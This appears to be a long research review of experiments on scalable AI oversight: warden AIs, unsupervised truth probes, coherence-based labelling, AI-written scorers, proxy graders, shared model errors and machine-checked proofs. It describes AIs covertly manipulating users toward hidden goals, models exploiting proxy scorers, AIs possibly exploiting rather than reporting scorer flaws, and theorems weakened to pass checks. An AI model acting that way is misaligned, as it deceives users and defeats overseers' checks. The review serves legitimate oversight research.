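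*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second AI could protect people from a manipulative one. Each of 120 people had four conversations with an AI, and in two of them it had a goal that was known to the experimenters but hidden from the participant. For example, it might try to make them hire the weaker of two candidates, invest in a fund with a high fee, or give a coding assistant access to all their personal files. It succeeded 65.4% of the time. Other participants had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. With a warden, the manipulative AI succeeded only 30.4% of the time, even though the warden was the weaker model. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios and 19 points in the hiring scenario, where the effect was statistically uncertain.

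This result supports the idea that people can deal safely with a capable AI they don't trust if a less capable one helps them. However, the warden was honest, so the experiment doesn't answer the circularity objection that people would need a reason to trust the warden too. Participants did trust it, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average. When the main AI was harmless and gave good advice, the warden's honest mistakes made people 8.6 points less likely to reach the right decision. A hostile warden could presumably do much more damage by warning people against good advice or staying silent about bad advice.

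### Selecting judgements by confidence, agreement and person

Even if AI help has mixed effects, a score function based on how sure people say they are might still identify good judgements. Carro and colleagues tested this on judgements people made after reading a debate. Overall, 61.3% were right. Among those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of the judgements met that threshold.

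Confidence does predict accuracy, then, but a quarter of the most confident judgements were wrong. If an argument had five steps, each with an independent 75% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only 24%. This is probably too pessimistic for an argument network, because small steps should be easier to judge than whole claims about unfamiliar technology. Barstad's scheme depends on how much easier they are, which none of these experiments measured.

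Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Agreement can't reveal shared errors. In six cases from the reasoning puzzles used by Shi and colleagues, a rule based on agreement replaced a right answer from Sonnet with a wrong human one. In five of them, two raters had independently given the same wrong answer, "unknown, unknown, unknown", while Sonnet's five attempts had varied more, so the rule chose the human answer. The opposite also happened on unsafe tasks for the household robot. In 39 cases that the human raters had got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times.

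Barstad would also give more weight to people who are hard to fool. The Covid-19 experiment suggests that being hard to fool is different from being well informed. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The mainstream group was slightly more accurate at the start. But when a single adviser argued against a correct answer, the mainstream group kept that answer in 39.5% of sessions, and the sceptics kept it in 60.9%. When the sceptics were wrong and the adviser was right, they changed their minds nearly as often as the mainstream group did (72.1% against 77.5%), so they weren't simply ignoring the adviser.

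Each group had 34 people, so these differences could easily shrink in a larger study. Still, they give some support to Barstad's idea of measuring resistance to persuasion directly. They also show a risk in choosing reviewers by their knowledge or general accuracy, since the more accurate group here was easier to mislead.

### Using models to predict people

None of these studies directly tested predicted judgements against the answers of particular people, but some used AI models to imitate kinds of people, which allows a rough comparison.

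Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographic details and Covid-19 beliefs of different kinds of people and had them judge debates. These imitations were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The higher accuracy makes them better judges but less useful for predicting human judgements, because they must be leaving out at least some of the mistakes people make. A score function needs information about those mistakes to avoid them.

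In the study by Carro and colleagues, imitations could also fail to reproduce the effect of an argument. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true general beliefs about each technology in half of the imitations and false ones in the other half, much as they had balanced the human participants. Reading a debate improved the people's accuracy by 16 points, but the imitations' accuracy fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. Among imitations with false beliefs, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same instructions, improved by about 10 points, so a forecast of whether debate works would have depended heavily on the choice of model.

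Wachowiak and colleagues also ran their persuasion experiment on simulated people, in 16,212 conversations. Hostile AIs achieved their hidden goals in 34.7% of them, about half the rate with real people. The simulations covered 14 scenarios instead of four and used different models, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But if simulated people really are harder to persuade, a score function that used them to find reviewers who are hard to fool would overestimate how safe those reviewers are.

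A score function could also try to predict whether people will be right, without predicting what they will say. Shi and colleagues tested two methods of this kind on new material. For the first, they wrote rules in plain English based on Xu and colleagues' findings, for example that people are good at noticing emotional manipulation and AI is better at auditing long technical records. A language model then applied the rules to each question to decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. On average, this was no better than always using the AI. It scored 4.6 points higher than the AI alone on Liar's Bench and 6.9 points lower on CulturalBench.

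The second method trained a predictor on 794 questions for which the researchers already knew whether people and a small AI model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had been right. When choosing which of the two to trust on new questions, the predictor chose people 95.8% of the time. On the two datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, it had the same accuracy as always choosing people. Always choosing people was better than always choosing the model on the cultural questions, where people were right 71.2% of the time and the model 61.5%. It was slightly worse for judging whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously, where people scored 61.0% and the model 63.8%. Nobody had picked these questions to defeat the predictor, whereas a hostile AI would choose the steps of its argument to do so.

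## Experiments on contradiction tests and AI-written scorers

Barstad expects that, under the right restrictions, a scorer that never supports both sides of a question will usually track the truth. No known experiment has tested this with argument networks. Since 2022, though, several groups have searched without human labels for sets of answers that don't contradict each other, and then compared those answers with the truth.

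### Freedom from contradiction as a clue

When a language model reads a sentence, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called *activations*. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched these activations for a sign of whether a statement is true. A model that has learned to imitate or please people may write falsehoods, but its activations might still reflect the truth.

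Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small function called a *probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the statement is true. Let p⁺ be this number for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the number for the "No" statement. CCS looks for the weights that give the lowest average value, or *loss*, of

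(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The part before the plus sign is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The part after it is the confidence term, which is small only if the probe gives at least one of the statements a probability near 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
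| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

In Barstad's terms, the probe in the last row has wiggle room because it supports both answers. The probe in the middle row has no reach because it gives no definite answer. The loss penalises both faults, much as a second-level score would.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% when Burns and colleagues asked the same models directly. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put questions with wrong answers before each new question. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, CCS sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling was more accurate.

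### Why any feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a perfect score on this loss says nothing about truth. Take any rule h that answers each question with 0 or 1, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

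One of the two numbers is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0 and the letter-counting probe has the lowest possible loss. Another theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers while keeping exactly the same loss. The change is to replace p with 1 − p on the questions where the probe's answers differ from the chosen ones.

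These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a search will find them. A real probe can only add up weighted activations, which excludes many arbitrary rules. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, a model called Chinchilla read film reviews, and the probes had to sort them into positive and negative. The researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, and many CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

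Real data is unlikely to contain stray words like "banana", so the next experiment was more realistic. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whose opinions everybody copies and gave her randomly chosen verdict on the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's verdict. In a subtler version, the task was to sort short texts by topic, and the prompts gave only a general description of Alice's position. Almost half of the CCS probes then followed her opinion on texts about companies, though the method still did fairly well on other topics. Barstad describes this kind of failure, which occurs only under particular conditions, and here it arose without anybody designing it.

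Barstad's second-level test, which looks for permitted scorers that contradict each other, would probably have caught the bias about companies. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, but only about half of them followed Alice, so comparing them would have exposed the disagreement. The test would have failed when the prompts stated Alice's verdicts, because the probes no longer split into two groups and their agreement would have looked like success.

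CCS lacks some protections that Barstad wants. The probe receives information about the whole prompt, including Alice's verdict, whereas a score function would not receive the text. Each question is also independent of the others, so a rule about bananas never has to lead to an argument that reviewers accept. But the probe is about as simple as a function can be, and it still picked up the wrong feature.

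### Asking for labels that predict each other

Contradictions rule out too little, so the next attempt added a stronger requirement. Jiaxin Wen, who had led the study of how RLHF teaches models to mislead people, proposed *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM) with colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a whole set of statements as true or false and give the set D a score of

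U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) is the number of contradictions between labels, and α is a weight, usually between 20 and 50. P(D) is the *mutual predictability* of the labels:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements)

Here yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ, and the probability comes from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on human feedback. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others.

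Four statements from the study show what this adds.

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

A labelling avoids contradictions if it marks exactly one of statements 1 and 2 as true, and exactly one of 3 and 4. Four labellings meet this condition, and with 1,000 such pairs, 2^1,000 would. Mutual predictability favours the labelling that marks 2 and 4 as true, because both follow from the same idea of harmlessness.

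A realistic dataset has too many possible labellings for any computer to try, so ICM starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs any contradictions that result. It keeps every change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T shrinks as the search goes on.

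The researchers then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on other labels. The last column shows accuracy after training on correct labels, except for the choice between replies, where the labels came from crowdworkers.

| Task | CCS probe | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
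| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

These results are impressive for a method that uses no human labels. Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake, and one of them repeated the work independently with different code and a different model. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM elicited an ability that human labels could not have taught. The result on misconceptions is the most encouraging for Barstad, whose scheme is weakest where reviewers share a false belief. But these misconceptions are famous, and a model's training data will have included many corrections of them.

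Wen and colleagues also tested ICM at a larger scale. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of outputs, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so the comparison can't reveal faults which that model also misses.

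ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

### What coherence selects for

Researchers disagree about which part of ICM makes it effective. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, because removing the penalty for contradictions made little difference on the misconceptions. But removing it nearly always led the search to give every statement the same label on the choice between replies. A commenter on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a LessWrong post about the method, was replicating the work and found consistency to be a much larger factor. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple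 Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that even examples with random labels help a model by showing it the task. They also see no strong reason to expect such techniques to draw out superhuman knowledge, since the techniques may fail where people hold false beliefs that are consistent and prominent.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) theorises that maximising coherence helps because it favours simple rules. On this theory, a coherent set of labels is one that the pretrained model can describe briefly. Barstad also wants to favour simple rules, by penalising long code. But in ICM the AI's own expectations determine which rules count as simple. For a model that has learned from human writing, "what people usually say" may be as simple a rule as "what is true".

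A follow-up study, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), used ICM to infer the opinions of groups such as Democrats, Republicans and the people of various countries, without any data on what they really think. Since ICM can find coherent opinions for groups that disagree, coherence alone does little to show which opinions are correct. Given these inferred opinions as examples, a model predicted American political groups' answers to new survey questions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples were the groups' real majority answers. On two surveys, coherent examples led to about eight points more accuracy than equally accurate but less coherent ones.

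The same method therefore produces one coherent set of opinions for Democrats and another for Republicans, and the two sets must conflict wherever the parties disagree. Something other than coherence has to select between them, in this case the group named in the prompt. The study is more encouraging for Barstad's predictors, because it suggests that a model can infer a good deal about a group's judgements from its general knowledge. However, inferred examples helped a lot for Turkey and Jordan, gave no significant improvement for Nigeria and Russia, and made the predictions for Brazil worse. Majority opinions in a survey are also much easier to predict than one careful reviewer's verdict on a step in an argument.

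In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some other feature is more prominent than truth. They tested CCS, several other probes and, in place of ICM, a method that takes less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. One dataset contained political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Even when the prompts asked whether a statement was true, every method except combinations of many probes sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, perhaps because opinions are more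 prominent to models than grammar is.

The researchers also tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or all of the training examples were safe, as they probably would be in practice. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. No method that relied on the unlabelled examples scored above 75%. A probe trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 87% on the bigger of two models. This gives some support to Barstad's hope that functions which are right on checkable questions will also be right elsewhere. But the same probe scored only 67% on the smaller model, and the probe trained on numbers also followed political leaning in the PolitiFact test.

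Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against. A method's confidence does not help much in detecting them, since most methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths.

Repeating a question is an even weaker test. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied financial questions in ten ways and measured how consistently models from two families answered. Of all the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and 77.7% of those (nearly half of all wrong answers) did not vary at all. Consistently right answers can also be fragile. In an example from *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), a model named the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union correctly every time, but only 33.8% of the time when the prompt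 contained distracting material. The paper recommends checking related facts instead of repeating the question. Barstad's test benefits from the same idea when an AI looks for a false consequence of a conclusion, not just an argument against it.

### Letting AIs write the tests

Some experiments come closer to the other half of the proposal, in which AIs write the scorers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool for software developers who need to check thousands of AI outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, such as a word limit, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several candidate tests for each criterion, either short Python functions or instructions for an AI grader. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the test that agrees best with these marks.

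This has the two levels of Barstad's scheme, since AIs write the scorers and people's judgements score them. Let C be the share of bad outputs that the tests catch and F the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. EvalGen's score is

2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

A set of tests needs to do well on both measures, because rejecting everything gives F = 1 and a score of zero. Shankar and colleagues tried EvalGen on two tasks and compared it with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses its criteria without human help.

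| Task and system | Number of tests | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Medical notes, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% | 66% |
| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% | 54% |

When humans chose the criteria, there were fewer tests and they were sometimes better, but the results were still modest. The tests for medical notes missed two thirds of the bad outputs, even though no AI was trying to get past them. EvalGen used only 16 marked outputs per task, so more might have helped.

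Nine professional developers then used EvalGen on a program that picks out names from tweets. Most found the suggested criteria helpful, but their ratings of whether the final tests matched their own marks averaged 3.8 out of 7 and ranged from 1 to 6. A big reason was what Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*, in which grading outputs changes the criteria people use to grade them.

Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most names. Others added criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they had not expected, and one participant gave an output a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier marks. Participants could also mean different things by the same words. Two of them wanted no hashtags in the output and received the same code, which searched for the hashtag symbol. But when a tweet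 contained "#Nike", one wanted to keep the word "Nike" and the other wanted to remove it.

Criteria drift is a problem if people have to write the rules before AIs start competing. Barstad's scheme can adapt, because people may revise their restrictions when a test exposes a weakness. But the two participants with the proper-noun rule moved their standard towards what the AI was already producing. A capable AI could exploit this by getting people used to a harmless-looking flaw before the flaw matters. The drift also makes it less clear what a predictor should predict, since the same person may judge a step differently after seeing twenty others.

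One finding supports Barstad's preference for short code. Several developers wanted to read and choose the Python tests themselves, and found it harder to trust tests that relied on an AI grader. One said they would read a function of ten lines or fewer, but would judge a longer one by its results.

### Scorers under optimisation pressure

EvalGen's tests only had to sort existing outputs. Staying accurate is much harder for a scorer while another AI trains to satisfy it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, May 2026) studied this problem for tasks that an expert can judge well but not often enough to supply all the training feedback. A *proxy scorer* stands in for the expert during training. When the AI being trained starts to exploit the proxy, the expert judges some fresh outputs and the proxy learns from those judgements.

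Neither task had a clear right answer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. Each proxy was the same model as the one being trained. The "expert" was a stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. The study therefore shows how well a proxy can copy a better judge, not whether that judge is right.

Ye and Benton measured the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved:

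(score reached − starting score) / (best possible score − starting score)

The expert gave all of these scores. The best possible score was the one reached by training directly on the expert's scores, which raised the score for stories by 39 points.

| What the proxy received | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric written by the expert model | up to 35% | about 35% |
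| Fine-tuning on the expert's written judgements | 80–100% | 100% |

A *rubric* is a written guide to grading. Here an AI wrote it after comparing the expert's judgements with the proxy's, so it is a kind of AI-written scorer. Rubrics helped with the stories, using about a fiftieth as many expert judgements as direct training, but did not help with the plans. Revising a rubric after the model had learned to exploit it brought little further improvement in either case. With the stories, the proxy was soon giving nearly top marks to everything while the expert's scores stayed flat. Ye and Benton do not report how often individual outputs involved cheating, but a method that stops at 35% misses most of the possible improvement.

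Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's internal weights, worked far better. It needed more expert judgements than the rubrics did, but for the plans it still used only a tenth as many as direct training. The type of expert feedback also mattered. For stories, two versions of the proxy learned from the same number of judgements, one from the expert's scores alone and the other from both scores and written comments. The scores-only proxy began to fail within 200 training steps after every update, while the other could go 800 steps between updates. Given the same amount of data, a proxy that learned from comments alone did as well as one that learned from both.

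The likely reason is that a bare score leaves too many explanations open. If a story gets 62 out of 100, the cause may be its dull ending, its length or its vocabulary, and a proxy that relies on the wrong feature can still predict the scores of similar stories. Training then produces different kinds of stories, with the features the proxy wrongly rewards. Written comments show which features affected the score. However, the scores-only proxy gave its number directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first, so some of the advantage may come from that reasoning. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

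They give a formula for when training on a proxy should help. If each training step makes an output more or less likely in proportion to how far the proxy rates it above or below average, the expert's average score changes by approximately

η × average of (expert's score × proxy's rating relative to the average)

where η is the size of the step. The change is positive as long as the outputs that the proxy prefers are usually ones the expert prefers too. But this agreement shrank as training went on, and the expert's scores sometimes fell even while it was still positive. For Barstad, this means that a predictor's accuracy on today's arguments says little about its accuracy on the arguments that an AI will write after a thousand rounds of competition. The study also points to a remedy that fits the scheme well, which is to collect reviewers' reasons and not just whether they agree. Barstad's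 meta-questions about the quality of a step already do some of this.

### Whether different AIs make different mistakes

Rival AIs can expose each other's errors only if they don't all make the same ones. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were independent, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Any measure of similarity has to subtract this. A standard one is

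(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 95% of the questions, this gives (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used an extended version of this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as AI improves.

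Measuring similarity this way requires known answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) detects part of the similarity without known answers, by pairing each claim with its complement. This is close to Barstad's test for wiggle room. If two models both accept a claim and both accept its opposite, they must share an error, although nobody knows which of the two answers is wrong. Suppose two models judge 100 claims and their opposites, and both models accept both sides in 12 cases. They then share at least 12 errors across the 200 statements. In the paper, this minimum was above zero for most pairs of models.

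The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both models wrongly accept a claim and consistently reject its opposite. Reading the models' activations instead of their answers reduced false agreement only by making the models more accurate, and did not make their errors more independent. The remaining shared errors were also more often consistent, and so harder to detect. This is direct evidence for the worry that removing contradictions, as Barstad's scheme does, may leave behind errors that contradiction tests can't detect.

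How much this matters depends on how many contradictions all the AIs miss. If every AI misses the same 30%, they can find at most 70%, however many AIs search.

### Traits that pass between AIs

Models can also become more alike through training on each other's outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and trained another copy of the original model on them. The new model chose owls about 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%. In another version, the numbers came from a model that had picked up harmful behaviour, and the model trained on them picked up some of it too, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

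The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same or a closely matched original model. Barstad's advice to use AIs built in different ways is therefore good, but developers would have to apply it to the training data and starting weights as well as the design. The result is also relevant to Barstad's plan to strip the content from whatever a score function receives, because a list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader can still carry information that another AI picks up.

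Barstad's scheme needs only one AI to report a contradiction, but if the AIs see each other's work, it's possible that none will. Once one AI finds a flaw in the second-level score, the others may exploit it too instead of reporting it. Barstad would reward them for reporting it, but nobody knows whether the reward would be enough. Keeping the AIs apart until they have submitted their findings would be a sensible precaution, although Barstad's plan to have AIs attack each other's networks requires them to see some of each other's work.

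### Restrictions that remain untested

No known experiment has tested any of Barstad's restrictions on AI-written score functions. These include penalising the functions' length while rewarding low wiggle room, limiting them to human-made building blocks or a fixed list of questions, and hiding the arguments' text from them. Nor has any known experiment rewarded AIs for finding two permitted functions that contradict each other. The closest existing methods each cover only part of the proposal. A CCS probe has a very restricted form, but it isn't written by an AI. EvalGen uses people's marks to select AI-written scorers, but doesn't check whether the scorers contradict each other.

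Researchers could run a first experiment without a superintelligent AI. They could take several thousand claims with known answers and give the predictor a false belief about one topic, such as deleted shortcuts. Several models would then compete to write short score functions under Barstad's rules, without access to the answers on that topic. The researchers could count how often the winning functions accept the false belief and how often the search for contradictions reveals it.

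## Records from systems in use

Mathematicians and software companies already rely on AI work that nobody has read in full. Their records cover far more work than the experiments do, but rarely include a comparison group or a list of right answers. People can learn from these records how much effort checking takes and which mistakes were found, but not how many mistakes remain.

### A proof that nobody had read

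Lean is a program for checking mathematical proofs. Somebody writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small part of the program, the *kernel*, checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, which Alpöge had produced with Anthropic's model Claude, and a four-page note. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines within a day. The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, then certified it. Nobody had to trust Claude or follow the argument to check the proof. The checking went so quickly partly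 because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written years earlier.

A proof checker is the closest thing in use to one of Barstad's score functions. It can only check claims that somebody can state formally. If the rules of logic are consistent and the program has no bugs, nobody can get both X and not-X past it, so it has no wiggle room. Lean's kernel recently had a bug that undermined this guarantee, so for the Riemann hypothesis people also used other, independently written checkers. Fukui notes that there is a formal proof that two of these never accept a false proof. Barstad similarly wants people to compare programs built in different ways.

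A checker can also expose a mistake that its user has an incentive to overlook. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof but found no error, and suggested writing it in Lean. AI agents did most of the typing. To formalise the last step, Fukui had to state a separate claim that the manuscript had passed over, and then saw that the manuscript didn't prove it.

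### Whether it was the right theorem

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory needed much more human judgement. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written, computer-checked proof that a pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed the proof. Their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced.

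More than a week after the announcement, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the formal proof with a written version, which was 1,147 pages long according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was initially a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission that no proof checker would have detected.

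Lean would never have reported that the theorem was too weak, because a weak theorem can have a valid proof. Mistakes that make a theorem false are easier to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but accidentally allows zeros. It is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean will not accept any proof of it. An AI optimised to produce accepted proofs will therefore be held back by misstatements that make a theorem false, but benefit from those that make it easier to prove.

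Most of OpenAI's mathematics has had less scrutiny. In October the company released 722 manuscripts, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half of them were unverified at the time. Lean code came with 290 of the results, but Xena points out that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it had.

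Sometimes the statement itself is too long to check comfortably. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to Xena, nobody is known to have claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable evidence against accidental errors, since a random mistake would probably have made the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that an AI didn't deliberately make the theorem easier to prove.

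Other AIs can help with papers that have no formal proof. The system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area, and found nontrivial mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal models had missed. This supports Barstad's plan to have AIs from different sources look for faults in each other's work, though a mistake in a proof doesn't necessarily make the theorem false.

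### Twice as many changes to software

Software has no equivalent of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because users rarely write down everything they want from a program. Companies mostly rely on tests and review by colleagues. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The number of pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the share later undone did not rise.

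This is encouraging, but a reversion happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Counting reversions can therefore miss many problems, as an invented example shows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious flaw | 20 (2%) | 60 (3%) |
| Flaws that somebody notices | 10 | 20 |
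| Changes reverted | 5 (0.5%) | 10 (0.5%) |
| Flaws that nobody notices | 10 | 40 |

The reversion rate is the same in both columns, but the number of unnoticed flaws has quadrupled. Security flaws are especially likely to be missed, since a program with one can work normally until somebody attacks it. There is no evidence that unnoticed flaws increased like this at the company, but the reversion rate can't rule it out.

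The other measurements are also hard to interpret. After the order, reviewers' comments per change rose by roughly 40%, while average review time barely changed. More comments could mean more careful reviewers, worse code or more automated reviewers. The order also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes, which would raise the number of changes without producing more software. AI adoption explained only part of the increase. The cost is clearer, because spending on AI tools per change rose more than tenfold, not counting the time people spent on review.

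Outside software companies, checking is often much more casual. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described a recent task they had used AI-written code for. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. These are minimum figures, because researchers may have done checks they didn't mention.

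The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. This is a problem for any score function that gives more weight to confident reviewers, because their confidence may come partly from trust in the AI whose work they are judging. Barstad partly avoids this by asking about small steps and by testing whether people's stated confidence matches their accuracy.

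### Flaws that nobody has fixed

In the debate about whether judging work is easier than producing it, Christiano argued that people can usually confirm a security flaw quite easily once an AI has pointed it out. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has tried this on a large scale since April 2026. Anthropic uses its models to search important software for flaws, reports some of those it finds to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source programs, and publishes a ledger of the results.

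*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, by the security firm VulnCheck (2026), and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, by Poireault (2026), give these figures for early November.

| Findings in Anthropic's ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
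| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

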